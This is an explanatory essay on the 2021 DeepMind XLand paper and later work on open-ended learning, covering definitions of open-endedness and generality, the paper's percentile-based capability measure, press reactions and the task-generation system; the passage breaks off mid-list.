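# Is open-ended learning necessary for generally capable AI? The 2021 claim and the evidence since

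## What do "open-ended learning" and "generally capable" mean?

Open-ended learning is a way of training AI in which the challenges keep changing in response to the learner, so that it keeps learning. In most machine learning, engineers choose a task or a dataset, train a system until its performance levels off, and move on. Researchers in open-ended learning draw on processes with no fixed endpoint, such as biological evolution and human technology, where each invention makes others possible.

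Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) at the AI company DeepMind reported in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* that an agent trained on ever-changing tasks in a simulated world called XLand could play many games it had never met. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that any artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI) must be open-ended. ASI is AI that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.

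Neither "open-ended learning" nor "general" has a settled definition. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 200 machine learning papers used the term "open-ended learning" in 2022, and very few defined it.

### Learning from reward

The XLand agent learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, explain the set-up with a small game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will land heads. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one.

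The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The guess is the agent's action, how the coins land is its observation, and the dollar or nothing it receives is its reward. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has seen so far into its next action.

With fair coins, exactly one head shows in half of all rounds, so the best policy always guesses one and earns an average of 50 cents a round. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, both land heads in 81% of rounds, and always guessing one earns an average of 18 cents. A better policy counts the heads and changes its guess once the coins look biased. A reinforcement learning agent has to learn such a rule through training. The training algorithm tries out actions and adjusts the policy to make those that brought more reward more likely. In modern systems the policy is a neural network,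 and training changes its internal numbers.

### Training tasks and test tasks

The game with one particular pair of coins is a single task. A task space is the set of all tasks that an environment can express, which here means one task for every possible pair of biases. The training distribution is how often each task comes up during training, so an agent that meets fair coins 99% of the time will learn mostly about fair coins.

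To find out whether an agent has learned more than its training tasks, researchers keep some tasks out of training and use these held-out tasks only for testing. Zero-shot performance is how well the agent does on a new task without any further training on it. The agent can still improve during a zero-shot test by using what it has observed so far. For example, a policy that counts heads can play the first few rounds with an unfamiliar pair of coins badly and the later rounds well, even though its network doesn't change.

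For a long time, researchers mostly skipped this kind of test. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that popular benchmarks, including a set of Atari video games, score a policy on the same environment it trained on, and that policies that excel there often fail after slight changes. In Procgen, a suite of games from OpenAI, a program generates the levels of each game. The agent trains on a fixed set of 200 levels and is then tested on the full range the program can produce. Even so, the training and test levels come from the same generator. Testing on tasks from a different distribution is a separate and usually harder problem, and Kirk and colleagues warn that what improves performance in one setting could reduce it in another.

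The training distribution need not stay fixed. In 1985 researchers taught a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart by starting with long, light poles and moving gradually to shorter, heavier ones. That curriculum was handmade. An automatic curriculum is a rule that chooses the next training tasks from the learner's current performance. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL*, describe it as a function $\mathcal{D}$ that takes in the record of past interactions and picks a task. The aim is

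$$\max_{\mathcal{D}} \int_{T \sim \mathcal{T}_{\text{target}}} P_T^N \, dT,$$

where $P_T^N$ measures how well the agent does on task $T$ after $N$ steps of training. In words: choose training tasks so that, when training ends, the agent does as well as possible across the tasks that matter.

Nobody can optimise this quantity directly, so designers use stand-ins. Some curricula favour tasks on which the agent is currently making progress. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that stores tasks with high estimated regret, meaning tasks on which the agent earns much less reward than it could. The method then trains the agent on a mix of stored and newly generated tasks. Self-play, in which an agent competes against present or past versions of itself, is also a curriculum, because the opponent improves along with the learner. Generating tasks at random provides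 variety but does not adapt to what the agent can do.

An automatic curriculum is only one part of open-ended learning. The formula above uses a set of target tasks and a number of steps that are both chosen in advance. A curriculum with 200 levels, for example, will eventually run out of levels, however well it orders them.

### When is a process open-ended?

Stooke and colleagues say that under their training process "the agent never stops learning." This would be too broad as a definition of open-ended learning, because an environment that alternates between two conditions can keep a forgetful agent relearning the same two policies forever without learning anything new. Sigaud and colleagues therefore base their definition on novelty. They call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something the observer regards as new. They admit that trivial processes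 can also meet this definition. An agent whose goals are to count to one, then to two, then to three, and so on without end would qualify for an undemanding observer.

Hughes and colleagues add a further condition and define "new" in terms of prediction. In their definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be almost anything, such as aircraft designs, research papers, or successive versions of a game-playing agent. An observer builds a statistical model of the sequence and uses it to predict later artifacts. The symbol $\ell(t,T)$ denotes the error in predicting artifact number $T$ when the observer has seen only the first $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over chance.

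The system shows novelty if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

If the observer's model is frozen at any time $t$, then for any later artifact $T$ there is a still later artifact $T'$ that the frozen model predicts less well than $T$.

The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

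Here the artifact $T$ stays fixed as the history grows, and an observer who has seen more of the sequence predicts $T$ better than one who has seen less. A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if both conditions hold.

For example, suppose a student reads a laboratory's papers in order, and the error in predicting paper $T$ after reading the first $t$ papers is $T-t$. After three papers, the error is 2 for the fifth paper and 7 for the tenth, and it keeps growing for later papers, so there is novelty. After six papers, the error for the tenth has dropped to 4, and each further paper the student reads lowers it again, so there is learnability.

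Two imaginary televisions show why neither novelty nor learnability is enough alone. The first displays only uniform random noise. It is learnable because an observer can learn the statistics of the noise better and better. But once the observer knows them, novelty fails, because although individual frames remain unpredictable, no future frame is harder to predict on average than any other. On the second television, someone occasionally switches the channel to a new, arbitrary pattern. Each switch may bring a surprise, but learnability fails because the earlier channels have no connection with the next one, so having watched them does not help the observer predict it. A definition based only on surprise could count this second television as open-ended if the switching never stopped.

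Taken literally, the learnability condition requires every additional artifact to improve every later prediction, so a single confusing research paper would violate it. Hughes and colleagues call their version "rather strict" and suggest a weaker one, in which a longer history only has to be unlikely to make predictions worse.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. If a system keeps designing new aircraft, a mouse may find each design new but can learn nothing from the series. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs both surprising and instructive, so the system is open-ended for the student. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand every design and be surprised by none. The observer's choice of error measure also determines which features of an artifact count. For example, a reader of research papers does not care about the font. To stop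 observers from choosing a measure that gives the result they want, the definition requires them to fix it before they know anything about the system.

Open-endedness also depends on the time horizon. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some horizon, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them over any horizon. Their example is a person reading Wikipedia articles in order of increasing difficulty. For a while each article brings something new, and the earlier ones help with the later ones. Eventually the reader starts to forget. Having once read about derivatives is little help with the article on the chain rule if the reader no longer remembers what a derivative is, and at that point learnability fails. So a fixed body of text can look open-ended to a reader with a limited memory. Nobody can watch a system forever, so an experiment can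 show only that a process stayed open-ended for a stated observer for as long as it ran.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that an agent could keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They propose measuring the information an agent needs to get more reward. For a reward level $\rho$, their "bit-equivalent" $B_\rho$ is the least information about the hidden facts of an environment that lets an agent choose actions with an average reward of $\rho$. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward in a way that makes the average bit-equivalent grow in proportion to time.

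They work this out for bandit problems, which are idealised slot machines with unknown payouts. An environment with ten machines is not open-ended, however long the agent plays, because specifying which machine to pull never takes more than about 3.3 bits. Their open-ended example amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value. Most of the values are negative, and about one in six is positive. The reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, plus random noise. There is always another good switch to find, and finding it takes information. Bandits are very different from the environments used to train versatile agents, so this is a proof of concept for the definition and not yet a usable test. The criticism still stands that meeting the 2024 definition does not show that an agent's abilities are growing.

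### Three senses of "general"

A generally capable system is competent across a wide range of tasks. The exact meaning depends on which tasks the range includes, and researchers use the phrase in at least three senses.

One is breadth within a single task space. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define the generality of a model $M$ as its expected performance over a distribution $Q$ of tasks,

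$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)],$$

where $f_M(t)$ is the model's score, between 0 and 1, on task $t$. Change $Q$ and the answer changes. They imagine a robot built to play handball and badminton that fails at polo. If $Q$ covers only the first two sports the robot is as general as could be, and if $Q$ includes polo it is not. When Stooke and colleagues call their agent generally capable, the range is the held-out tasks of XLand. An agent can be generally capable in this sense without being able to hold a conversation.

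Legg and Hutter push breadth to its limit. They summarise some 70 definitions of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then take the range to be every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, provided that its total reward is bounded:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

$V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it excelled in one complex environment and could do nothing in the rest. Its opponent Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player if the rules had changed. Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no algorithm computes $K$ for every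 environment, so it serves as an ideal rather than a test.

Another sense is human-level breadth across real tasks, which is what most people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and divides cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. Hughes and colleagues also use "AGI" for human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, and cite Legg and Hutter for it. The citation fits only loosely, because the formula above doesn't use human performance as a standard, and Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score especially well on it.

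Researchers disagree about how much breadth a system needs to count as generally capable. Some sort systems into narrow and general. Others use a scale, such as the five levels reported in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the highest of which is a system that can do every human cognitive task. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard altogether, arguing that human cognition is itself specialised.

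The remaining sense concerns how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He instead measures intelligence by how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge, on tasks that neither it nor its developers anticipated. He agrees that human intelligence is specialised, but because no mind is general in an absolute sense, he thinks human tasks are the only range worth measuring against for now. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale.

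Chollet also ranks generalisation by how broad it is. Local generalisation is handling new examples from a familiar source. Broad generalisation is handling a wide category of related tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. Extreme generalisation is handling entirely new kinds of task. In his view, testing an agent on unseen levels of a game it trained on tests only local generalisation. The benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by counting actions. Test-takers have to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game as they play. If a capable human finishes a level in 10 actions and an AI agent takes 100, the agent scores the square of 10/100, or 1%.

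In practice, an agent can be generally capable in one sense but not another. An agent that masters a huge task space after an enormous amount of training has shown breadth within that space. Finding out how quickly it would learn something outside the space requires a separate experiment.

### Helpful, sufficient or necessary

"Leads to", in the 2021 title, and "is essential for", in the 2024 one, are different relations, and neither is the same as "helps".

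An experimenter can test whether open-ended learning helps by training two agents with the same resources, one on tasks that adapt to it and one on a fixed distribution, and comparing them on held-out tasks. The sufficiency claim is that open-ended learning by itself produces general capability. One clear case of a process that stays open-ended but produces only narrow abilities would refute it.

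The necessity claim is that AI cannot, or in practice will not, become generally capable without open-ended learning. Successful open-ended systems cannot establish this, because they do not show what happens without it. The relevant evidence comes from systems built in other ways. If one of them is competent across some range of tasks, open-ended learning is not necessary for that range. It might still be necessary for a wider range or a higher standard, such as surpassing people rather than matching them.

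It is also ambiguous what has to be open-ended. In the 2021 paper, open-ended learning is a training method in which the tasks change as the agent improves, while the 2024 definition treats open-endedness as a property of what a system produces over time. The two overlap because the successive versions of an agent in training are a sequence of artifacts that an observer can try to predict. But engineers can freeze an agent after adaptive training, and it may then never produce anything new. Hughes and colleagues give the related case of an algorithm that automatically builds general AI solely to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Once the test was passed, the algorithm would not need to produce anything else new.

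Conversely, a model trained on a fixed dataset could in principle become part of a larger system that keeps making discoveries, for instance by proposing ideas, testing them and building on the results. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places current systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, with language models that have an added memory in between. An argument that superhuman AI must keep producing discoveries is therefore about open-endedness as a property of the system, and does not settle whether open-ended training is the only way to build it.

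## What did the 2021 paper claim about open-ended learning?

Stooke and colleagues report on one training process in one simulated world, XLand. The title of their 2021 paper, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, is broader than the text. It has no qualifier and does not mention XLand, so a reader could take it to mean that open-ended learning is sufficient to reliably produce agents with general abilities.

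### The claims and their strength

The paper's firmest negative claim is that pure reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of tasks "does not succeed" in producing an agent that performs well across XLand. This is the closest the paper comes to claiming that open-ended learning is necessary, but the claim is based on the paper's own runs ("we find"), with no argument that a fixed distribution could never work. The full system combined changing tasks with a purpose-built neural network, populations of agents and several generations of training, so pure reinforcement learning on fixed tasks lacked more than the changing tasks. A larger network, a longer run or a better choice of fixed tasks might still succeed.

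Stooke and colleagues also make a firm claim about their own runs, writing that with a distribution that changes during training, "we achieve consistent learning of new behaviours." They write in the abstract that the agent "never stops learning", but they trained only five generations of agents, so at most they could have seen that the agent was still improving when they stopped. They use "open-ended learning" to include changes to the training objective as well as to the tasks. The first two generations trained with an objective that encourages exploration, and the later ones with the ordinary reward.

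The abstract describes the resulting agents as "generally capable across this vast space and beyond." The researchers had a measure for capability across the space, but "and beyond" is looser, and can only mean beyond the training distribution. The introduction's examples, such as hide and seek and capture the flag, lie far outside that distribution but are still XLand games, with the same controls, physics and language for stating goals. The researchers also gave the finished agent some extra training on new tasks, but these were XLand tasks too.

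The abstract also states that the agent can "score reward in every one of our humanly solvable evaluation levels." To score reward, an agent only has to meet its goal for one of a game's 900 timesteps. The "evaluation levels" are the program-generated test tasks, and the agent earned nothing on some other tasks that the researchers designed by hand. The conclusion uses softer wording, saying that the agents "appear to have broad ability".

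*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* gives two different descriptions of its training process. The abstract and conclusion call it "an open-ended learning process", while the section on how the parts fit together calls it "a potentially open-ended learning process", limited only by what the environment can express and by the agent's neural network. That section argues that the system doesn't pursue a score with a fixed maximum, because better agents raise the standard for later ones.

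A rising standard does not make learning open-ended if the challenges run out. XLand builds its goals from 212 simple conditions, such as one object being near another, so it can express an enormous but finite number of games. Stooke and colleagues point out that they could easily add relations and players, but the extra variety would then come from the researchers rather than the training process. As it stood, XLand could offer at most what Hughes and colleagues later called finite open-endedness, so "potentially" is the more accurate wording. Other researchers did not treat the problem as solved either. Wojciech Czarnecki, who co-wrote the paper, gave an invited talk on it at a 2022 workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. In their description of the workshop, the organisers called building a system that "generates endless, meaningful novelty" an open problem.

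Stooke and colleagues' most tentative claim is that their results "hint at the ability to train agents, without human demonstrations," that have general capabilities "across vast task spaces". The plural "spaces" extends the claim beyond XLand, but only as a hint. The claim is also limited to training without human demonstrations. The experiments included no agents that learned from examples of human play, so they can't show whether training on human data could also produce general agents.

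The researchers are also more confident about the causes of some behaviours than others. In one test, an agent had to arrange three cubes and shuffled them about until they satisfied its goal. The researchers call this experimentation "a potential consequence of an open-ended learning process". In another, later versions of the agent avoided conflict more often than earlier ones, and the researchers write that the change is "purely an effect of the dynamic training distribution". Their reason was that the versions had never trained against one another. But the experiment had no comparison agent trained on fixed tasks, so it cannot show that the changing distribution caused the difference.

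The paper does not claim that general intelligence requires open-ended learning. Neither the abstract nor the conclusion mentions artificial general intelligence, and "leads to" in the title describes one route without ruling out others. The title is also incomplete as a claim that open-ended learning is sufficient, because in the conclusion the researchers credit their results to the learning process combined with the environment. An equally open-ended process in a poorer environment might produce much less capable agents.

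### How the paper measures general capability

To rank agents by general capability, the researchers needed a score that works across thousands of different games. Average reward would mostly reflect the easy games, because a player earns one point for every timestep in which its goal holds. A good player might stand beside a cube for 800 timesteps in an easy game, but keep an opponent's cube at its own base for only 50 in a hard one. Judging each agent by its worst game wouldn't work either, because a single impossible game would give every agent a score of zero.

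General capability is "not strictly defined", Stooke and colleagues admit, but they list three things they want from an agent:

- It should fail catastrophically on as few tasks as possible, where catastrophic failure means earning no reward at all.
- It should be competent on as many tasks as possible.
- It should have broad ability in preference to narrow competence.

They turn this list into a measure by first dividing an agent's performance in each game by the best performance that known agents can achieve. For an agent $\pi$ with goal $g$, the normalised score is

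$$\widehat{\text{perf}}(\pi \mid g, \Pi_t) = \frac{\text{perf}(\pi \mid g, \Pi_t)}{\text{norm}(g \mid \Pi_t)}.$$

$\Pi_t$ is the collection of agents available at stage $t$ of the project. The numerator is the agent's average reward across worlds when it faces the co-players and co-player goals that are worst for it. The denominator is the highest such value that any agent or mixture of agents in the collection can reach.

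A mixture chooses between several agents at random, with fixed probabilities. Mixtures matter because some XLand games work like rock-paper-scissors. In one, a player who holds the yellow sphere gets a reward unless the opponent holds the purple one. Purple loses to black, and black loses to yellow. Opponents can easily counter an agent that always goes for yellow, but they can't predict which agent a mixture will choose. When each player's mixture is the best response to the other's, game theorists call the result a Nash equilibrium.

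A score of 1 therefore means that an agent does as well as the best mixture of known agents. That may fall well short of the best possible play, and the score isn't based on human performance. If better agents join the collection, the denominator rises, and an agent that hasn't changed gets a lower score. The argument that the process is potentially open-ended relies on this rising standard. To compare generations, the researchers measured the paper's results against a fixed set of older agents, so a new agent can score above 1.

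Next they sort an agent's normalised scores from lowest to highest and take the percentiles from 0 to 50. Percentile 0 is the score on the agent's worst game, and percentile 50 is its median score. Participation is the percentage of games in which the agent earns any reward, so an agent whose first non-zero score is at the 5th percentile has a participation of at least 95%. Scores above the median don't count, so an agent that is expert at 40% of games and earns nothing in the rest has a zero at all 51 percentiles.

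One agent is better than another only if it is at least as good at every percentile and strictly better at one or more:

$$\forall k:\ \text{perc}(\pi)[k] \ge \text{perc}(\pi')[k] \quad \text{and} \quad \exists k:\ \text{perc}(\pi)[k] > \text{perc}(\pi')[k].$$

Here $\text{perc}(\pi)[k]$ is agent $\pi$'s score at percentile $k$, and $k$ runs from 0 to 50.

Suppose two imaginary agents, A and B, each play five games.

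| Game | Best known reward | A's reward | B's reward | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near a cube | 800 | 800 | 400 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Hold a sphere | 600 | 600 | 300 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Hide from an opponent | 500 | 150 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Capture a cube | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Stop a ball rolling | 50 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.2 |

A has the higher average reward, 310 against 190, and the higher average normalised score, 0.46 against 0.40. Sorted from lowest to highest, A's normalised scores are 0, 0, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.0, and B's are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. With five games, percentiles 0, 25 and 50 are the lowest, second-lowest and middle scores, and the percentiles between them are interpolated linearly. B leads at all three, by 0.2 to 0, 0.4 to 0 and 0.4 to 0.3. So B is the better agent, even though A's normalised score is twice B's on two of the games.

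If A then learns to hide a little better and earns 250 in that game, its median rises to 0.5 and overtakes B's. B still leads at the lower percentiles, so neither agent is better than the other. Such a strict rule often ranks neither agent above the other, and the training system used a looser version. From the third generation on, to determine whether one agent should be replaced with a copy of another, the system compared only their 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles, and the better agent's three scores had to total over 1% more than the other's. The researchers chose the agent that would teach the next generation by its 10th percentile alone.

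The measure fits the three aims well, but it compares sorted scores rather than individual games, so two agents with quite different skills can have identical percentiles. It can show that one agent is more generally capable than another, but it sets no threshold for being "generally capable", so the title's use of that term depends on the researchers' judgement.

The percentiles also depend on which games are in the test set. Stooke and colleagues used 1,678 pairings of a world with a game and ran each with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. They balanced the set between competitive and cooperative games and between simple and complex goals, because a random sample of the games XLand can express would have missed much of the variety.

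### How DeepMind and others described the result in 2021

DeepMind's blog post *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, published with the paper on 27 July 2021, presents the work as an answer to a limitation of earlier systems such as AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go but had to learn each game from scratch. The post calls the XLand research "first steps" and an "important step toward creating more general agents". Near the end, it describes the agents as "starting to be generally capable within this task space", which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's abstract and, unlike the title, limits the claim to the task space.

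Elsewhere the post makes stronger claims. It describes the agent as able to "succeed at a wide spectrum of tasks", although scoring some reward is not the same as succeeding. It also describes the agents as "aware of the basics of their bodies and the passage of time". This is based on the paper's finding that the researchers could tell from the network's internal activity whether the agent was holding something and whether a game had just begun.

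DeepMind also gave a stricter version of the comparison rule, in which a better agent "exceeds performance on all percentiles". Taken literally, this version could never rank one agent above another on the paper's test set, because a few of the games are impossible and so every agent scores zero at percentile 0.

Some headlines went further than either text. Marginal Revolution's *A Step Closer to General AI* (2021) mostly reprints the opening paragraphs of DeepMind's post. It also quotes a comment by Daniel Kokotajlo on LessWrong, an online forum, that the result seemed "a somewhat big deal" and was "scary, given my timelines", meaning his forecasts for AI. Freethink's *DeepMind’s virtual playground suggests path to general AI* called XLand a potential path to a kind of AI that did not yet exist. A possible path to general AI is a much larger claim than general capability in XLand, but it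 does not imply that the path is the only one.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published a widely read explainer on LessWrong on 20 August. *What I Read* (2021), a blog that excerpted it, quotes its verdict of "an entirely unprecedented level of generality for a reinforcement-learning agent." This compares the agent only with other reinforcement learning agents. Most of them at the time could play only the game they had trained on, so an agent could be far more general than they were and still be narrow by human standards.

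Clark (2021), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 260*, was impressed but warned that "this isn't full generalization", because the agents had only handled unseen games inside the same simulator. He thought it was an open question how far their general behaviours could go. He also explained the result differently from the paper's title, as a case of pre-training, the method behind language models such as GPT-3, in which a network first learns from a large and varied body of data and then does better on other tasks. On that account, the agents became general because they trained on so many different games, and it might matter less that the games kept changing in response to them. The XLand system had both features, so its overall success fits either explanation. Stooke and colleagues also describe their method as "massively multitask RL pre-training" when they discuss giving the agent extra training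 on new tasks.

Two commentators disagreed about the work's significance in TechTalks' *Is DeepMind’s new reinforcement learning system a step toward general AI?*, published on 2 August. Chris Nicholson, chief executive of Pathmind, compared the agents to toddlers who take things out of a cupboard and put them back. He argued that skills learned for one goal carried over to others, much as they do in people. Sathyanaraya Raghavachary, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, called XLand "more of the same". He said the agents would not need 200 billion steps of training if they really understood the structure of their tasks.

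The two men were partly judging different things. Nicholson was talking about the range of things the agent could do, and Raghavachary about how much experience it needed to learn them, which is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. Raghavachary's objection is a fair response to the blog post's language about understanding, but the paper's measure of general capability does not include the number of training steps.

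TechTalks also linked the work to a recent paper in which other DeepMind scientists proposed that reward and reinforcement learning are enough to reach artificial general intelligence. That broader claim may help explain why people read so much into the XLand title.

Max Jaderberg, who co-led the XLand team and co-wrote the paper, described a more modest aim to Fortune (2021) that September. He thought the focus on superintelligence was mistaken and wanted "wide performance across as many tasks as possible", even if that meant giving up expert performance in any one of them. Czarnecki suggested that general agents could help with specialised tasks that have too little data or no good simulator.

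## How did the 2021 system keep generating new challenges?

In XLand, a program assembled new tasks at random, and a filter kept only those suited to an agent's current ability. As training went on, slower processes adjusted the filter, brought in stronger opponents and changed what the agents were rewarded for.

### Worlds, games and co-players

A task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is the starting scene, including the terrain, the objects and the players' positions. The game gives each player a goal. The co-players are the policies that control the other one or two players. Stooke and colleagues write a task with $n$ players as

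$$x = (w, (g_1, \dots, g_n), (\pi_2, \dots, \pi_n)),$$

where $w$ is the world, $g_i$ is the goal of player $i$, and $\pi_2$ to $\pi_n$ are the co-players' policies. Player 1 is the agent in training. A change to any part can change what the agent ought to do. Suppose its goal is to hold either a purple sphere or a yellow one. In an open room it should go to the nearer sphere. If a co-player runs off with the purple one, it should take the yellow one. If the co-player attacks on sight, it may have to hide or strike first.

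Each world is a walled rectangle of tiles at up to six heights, with ramps between them. A program places the tiles one at a time, and each tile limits which tiles can go next to it so that they fit together. The program then scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple and yellow. Every player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other makes an object or a player vanish for three seconds before returning it to where it started.

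The agent sees this world from its own position as a colour image of 72 by 96 pixels. It also receives its goal and a few readings, such as whether it is holding something. It doesn't see the other players' goals. Its own reward is hidden too, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded. A game lasts two minutes and is divided into 900 timesteps. At each timestep, the agent picks one of 2,100 combinations of moving, turning, grabbing and using its gadget.

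### How XLand writes a goal

Goals start from four relations: near, on, see and hold. "Near" means within one metre. Applying these relations to particular objects, players and floors gives the 212 simple conditions, such as "the purple sphere is near the yellow cube". "Not" can reverse any condition. Conditions joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. The test games allow up to three options per goal and three conditions per option.

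The reward at each timestep follows directly from this structure:

$$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s).$$

Here $s$ is the current state of the world, and $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 if condition $j$ of option $i$ is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum acts as "and" because it is 1 only if every condition in an option is true, and the maximum acts as "or" because it is 1 if at least one option is satisfied.

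One possible goal is "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow cube, or be on the blue floor". If the agent is holding the sphere on the blue floor, far from the cube, the first option is worth min(1, 0) = 0 and the second is worth 1, so the agent scores a point for that timestep.

Hide and seek needs only one condition per player:

$$g_{\text{seeker}} = \text{see}(\text{me}, \text{opponent}), \qquad g_{\text{hider}} = \text{not}(\text{see}(\text{opponent}, \text{me})).$$

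"Me" is whichever player has the goal, so both goals depend on whether the seeker can see the hider, and exactly one player scores at every timestep. DeepMind also describes a symmetric version in which each player has to see the opponent without being seen. In that version, two players who stand face to face both score nothing.

### How large the space is, and why it varies smoothly

Stooke and colleagues estimate that a world of 9 by 9 tiles has more than $10^{16}$ possible layouts. To get a lower bound, they considered only every other tile in each direction, which leaves 25 tiles. Each can have one of six heights, which gives $6^{25}$, or about $2.8 \times 10^{19}$, combinations. In a random sample, about 0.07% of the combinations let a player travel from any of the 25 tiles to any other, and there is always a way to fill in the remaining tiles to make a playable world. That comes to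 about $2 \times 10^{16}$ layouts. They say their figure already accounts for rotations and mirror images, but dividing by eight for these would leave about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$, though the difference hardly matters for a lower bound of this size.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* estimates that there are more than $10^{37}$ two-player games, built from more than $10^{18}$ different goals. In a rough count, there are about 1.3 million ways to pick three conditions out of 200, so three options of this kind give about $2 \times 10^{18}$ goals, and a pair of goals gives about $5 \times 10^{36}$ games. Some of these are the same game with its options in a different order, but allowing "not" in front of each condition adds far more games than there are duplicates.

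These totals overstate the variety. Swapping purple for yellow throughout a game counts as making a new game, even though the kind of challenge is the same. The estimate for games also assumes that each condition can be true or false regardless of the others, which isn't always physically possible. For example, a cube on the orange floor generally can't be on the blue, grey and white floors at the same time.

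The agents trained on only a tiny part of the task space. According to DeepMind, the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. An agent could therefore do well across XLand only if what it learned in one task helped in others.

This is why the researchers wanted the space to vary smoothly, so that a small change to a task usually makes a small difference to what it demands. Each condition in a goal is either true or false, and they define the distance between two goals as the share of possible combinations for which the goals give different rewards. For example, "hold the purple sphere" and "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow cube" involve two conditions, which have four combinations. The first goal gives a reward for two of them and the second for one. They differ only when the player is holding the sphere but isn't near the cube, so their distance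 is 0.25.

The share of combinations that bring no reward also rises by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75. Stooke and colleagues call this share exploration difficulty, and prove that it never differs between two games by more than the distance between them. To test worlds, they moved tiles in 9 by 9 layouts, up to 30 times each, and compared the lengths of the paths through them. Small edits mostly changed the path lengths only slightly.

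Smoothness matters because a reinforcement learning agent learns nothing useful from a task in which it never scores, so it has to reach hard tasks through easier ones that resemble them. An agent that can pick up a sphere in an open room has some chance of finding one behind a wall. From there it can progress to a sphere at the top of a ramp, and then to one that an opponent also wants.

The formal results do not guarantee such a path, however, because they concern the logic of goals and the shape of the terrain, not how hard a behaviour is to learn. DeepMind acknowledges that small changes to the environment sometimes make a large difference to the challenge. For instance, if the only ramp to a platform is removed, an agent that could have walked up must instead build a way to reach it.

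### Training a single agent

Training ran on three timescales, and the shortest was ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent played its current tasks, and within seconds the algorithm updated the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior. Each agent trained on eight of Google's TPU chips and processed about 50,000 timesteps a second. At that speed, the 200 billion timesteps that DeepMind reports for each agent in the final generation would take about 46 days. Those timesteps average about 65 full games for each of 3.4 million different tasks.

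The researchers designed the network around the way XLand writes its goals. An ideal player with several ways to earn reward can do at least as well as one restricted to any single way:

$$V^*(g) \ge \max_i V^*(\hat g_i).$$

$V^*(g)$ is the most reward a player can expect from the whole goal, and $V^*(\hat g_i)$ is the most it can expect from option $i$ alone.

One part of the network builds a memory of what the agent has seen, without using the goal. A goal-attention module then picks out what matters in that memory, once for the whole goal and once for each option, and estimates the future reward in each case. If an option has a higher estimated reward than the whole goal, the module shifts the agent towards pursuing that option.

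In one test, an agent was carrying a black pyramid to an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. Its goal also offered a reward for putting the pyramid near that sphere. The agent's estimate of this option's value rose sharply, and it changed course. The researchers had built the comparison between options into the network, so adaptive training alone does not explain this flexibility. They also trained the network to predict which of the goal's conditions were currently true, using correct answers from the simulator.

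### Choosing the next tasks

Dynamic task generation, the system's automatic curriculum, worked over hours. A program proposed a random task, after ruling out any world or game reserved for testing. The agent then played ten trial episodes of the task, and a control player that chose its actions at random played ten more. The task entered training only if it passed three tests. With the thresholds that Stooke and colleagues use as illustrations, these are:

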